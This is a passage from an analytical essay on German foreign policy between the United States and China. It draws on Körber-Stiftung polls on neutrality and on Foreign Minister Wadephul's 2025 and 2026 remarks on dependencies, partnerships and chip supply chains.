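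The fall was larger on trade than on China, which suggests that Trump's tariffs caused much of it. Over the same year, the share of Germans who called the United States a major threat to their economy rose from 17% to 38%. In September 2025, 73% said Europe was too cautious in asserting its economic interests against Washington.

#### Germans on China

In 2025, most Germans and most Americans called China a major threat to their economies. Fewer Germans (34%) were concerned about China trying to influence German public opinion, compared with 54% for Russia.

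The 2026 edition is titled "Germany Hedging?". According to the Körber-Stiftung's *How Germany and other middle powers see a changing world*, 83% of Germans want their country to stay neutral in the rivalry between the United States and China. On the morning of the forum, DW's *Weapons, war and wavering trust* (2026) reported this result and growing opposition to military aid for Ukraine.

Specialists seem to be moving the same way. In a separate survey of foreign policy experts and decision-makers for the Körber-Stiftung's *Emerging Middle Powers Report 2026* (2026), 53% of German respondents supported a non-aligned stance, up from 29% in the previous round. This figure is not directly comparable with the 83%, because the two surveys covered different groups and "neutral" need not mean the same as "non-aligned". The rise among experts is still striking because they know what Germany gets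 from its alliance with the United States.

#### Nothing about AI

The 2025 survey had no question on AI or technology, so it is a poor guide to what Germans would accept in practice. Someone who wants neutrality in general might still want to keep Chinese equipment out of the phone network, or might be willing to buy a Chinese electric car. The government would learn much more from a question on whether Germany should follow American chip controls.

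The essays in that issue are slightly more relevant. Jacob Schrot, who heads the office of Germany's new National Security Council, writes that this cabinet committee will mainly deal with issues where internal, external, economic and digital security overlap. Only the doctor Eckart von Hirschhausen seems to mention artificial intelligence, which he lists in an essay on global health among the things that health does not begin with.

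### Wadephul's keynote of 2025

Johann Wadephul used the survey in his speech to the forum on 25 November 2025, saying that the changing transatlantic relationship was "of concern to more than two-thirds of Germans". The published survey question was whether relations were good or bad, so "concern" was his interpretation, though a reasonable one.

Wadephul's argument started from the conflict between China and the United States. He expected the Americans to shift their attention and military capabilities away from Europe, because China's rise challenged them in technology, business, defence and ideology. Germany therefore had to state its interests clearly, he argued. One of these was to free the economy from "dangerous dependencies" by finding more sources of critical raw materials and components, and by making the economy more digital and less bureaucratic.

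This required partners beyond Germany's traditional allies, including governments with which it often disagrees. Wadephul said he had visited India early in his term, despite its close ties with Russia. He had also discussed rare earths in Bolivia and had made three trips since May to the Gulf, where governments were investing huge sums in "the technologies of the future". He said such countries wanted offers, such as closer cooperation on technology, rather than lectures. NATO and the EU would remain the basis of German policy, and he wanted to "remain transatlantic" while becoming more European as quickly as possible.

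Wadephul's reasoning is coherent, but he was vague about whom Germany depends on. The obvious case was China, which a month earlier had blocked exports of simple chips made by Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government took control of the firm. German carmakers warned that they might have to stop production. Wadephul mentioned neither the dispute nor Europe's reliance on American cloud services, software and AI chips.

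He did not mention AI, although Germany and France had hosted a summit on European digital sovereignty in Berlin a week earlier. One likely reason is that Germany has had a separate digital ministry since 2025. Leaving the subject to the digital minister avoids a dispute over responsibilities, but it also leaves out an important part of a speech about dependence.

It was also unclear what technology Germany would offer. In *The Berlin Pulse*, the Indian economist Surjit Bhalla suggested that Germany could bring technology to India through direct investment, along with its experience in industry and manufacturing. That is a realistic offer for manufacturing, but a Gulf government that wants to build AI data centres would more likely turn to an American or Chinese supplier.

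The public also had doubts about the general approach. When the pollsters asked in September, only 41% agreed with Wadephul's plan to focus foreign policy more on security, national interests and the economy, while 55% wanted Germany to put democracy, the rule of law and human rights first. Wadephul told the forum that interests and values did not contradict each other, so he would presumably reject the choice between them. His answer works better for deterring Russia than for buying raw materials or energy from authoritarian governments.

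*Wadephul wants clear representation of German interests* (diplo.news, 2025) reported that Wadephul announced a reorganisation of the foreign ministry in the speech. According to media reports, this would give security and economic policy their own departments by the summer of 2026. The article also quoted him on Trump's 28-point peace plan for Ukraine, which Washington had drawn up without the Europeans: "And we are involved, we are being heard." The quote is not in the ministry's text of the speech, so it probably comes from the interview that followed.

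### The forum of 24 November 2026

The Körber-Stiftung scheduled the sixteenth forum for 24 November 2026. Its early announcement, *Berlin Foreign Policy Forum 2026*, described a planned discussion of German foreign policy "in this age of growing multipolarity" and listed no speakers or sessions. It is unclear whether AI had a session of its own.

On the same day, German news agencies carried remarks by Wadephul that seemed to continue the argument of his 2025 keynote. According to dpa-AFX's *Wadephul* (2026), he wanted more alliances based on interests, even with governments whose politics differ from Germany's, because the United States, China and Russia were changing the world order. The headline quoted him as saying that common ground comes from hard-nosed interests. According to another agency report, *Wadephul verteidigt Ukraine-Hilfen* (2026), he warned against reducing support for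 Ukraine and said Germany had to persevere.

He probably said this at the Berlin Forum. The date and theme fit, and the warning about Ukraine would have been a natural reply to the foundation's new poll. But he may have said it elsewhere, because he had also spoken to the NATO Parliamentary Assembly in Berlin the day before, as NachDenkSeiten's *Wadephul* (2026) mentions, and ministers give several interviews in a week like that.

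Europe's weak position between the powers was plain that month. On 18 November, a day before a meeting of the United States, Russia and China, Wadephul insisted that Europe must take part in talks on ending the war in Ukraine, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Wadephul* (2026). Washington and Beijing had also opened official talks on AI in 2024 without the Europeans, and European companies have to follow American chip controls. Europe has some leverage because the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and these machines need mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies. Germany's role in producing them also makes the neutrality that 83% of Germans want hard to practise, because helping to keep the machines out of China means siding with the United States, while Washington will see pushing for their sale as siding with China.
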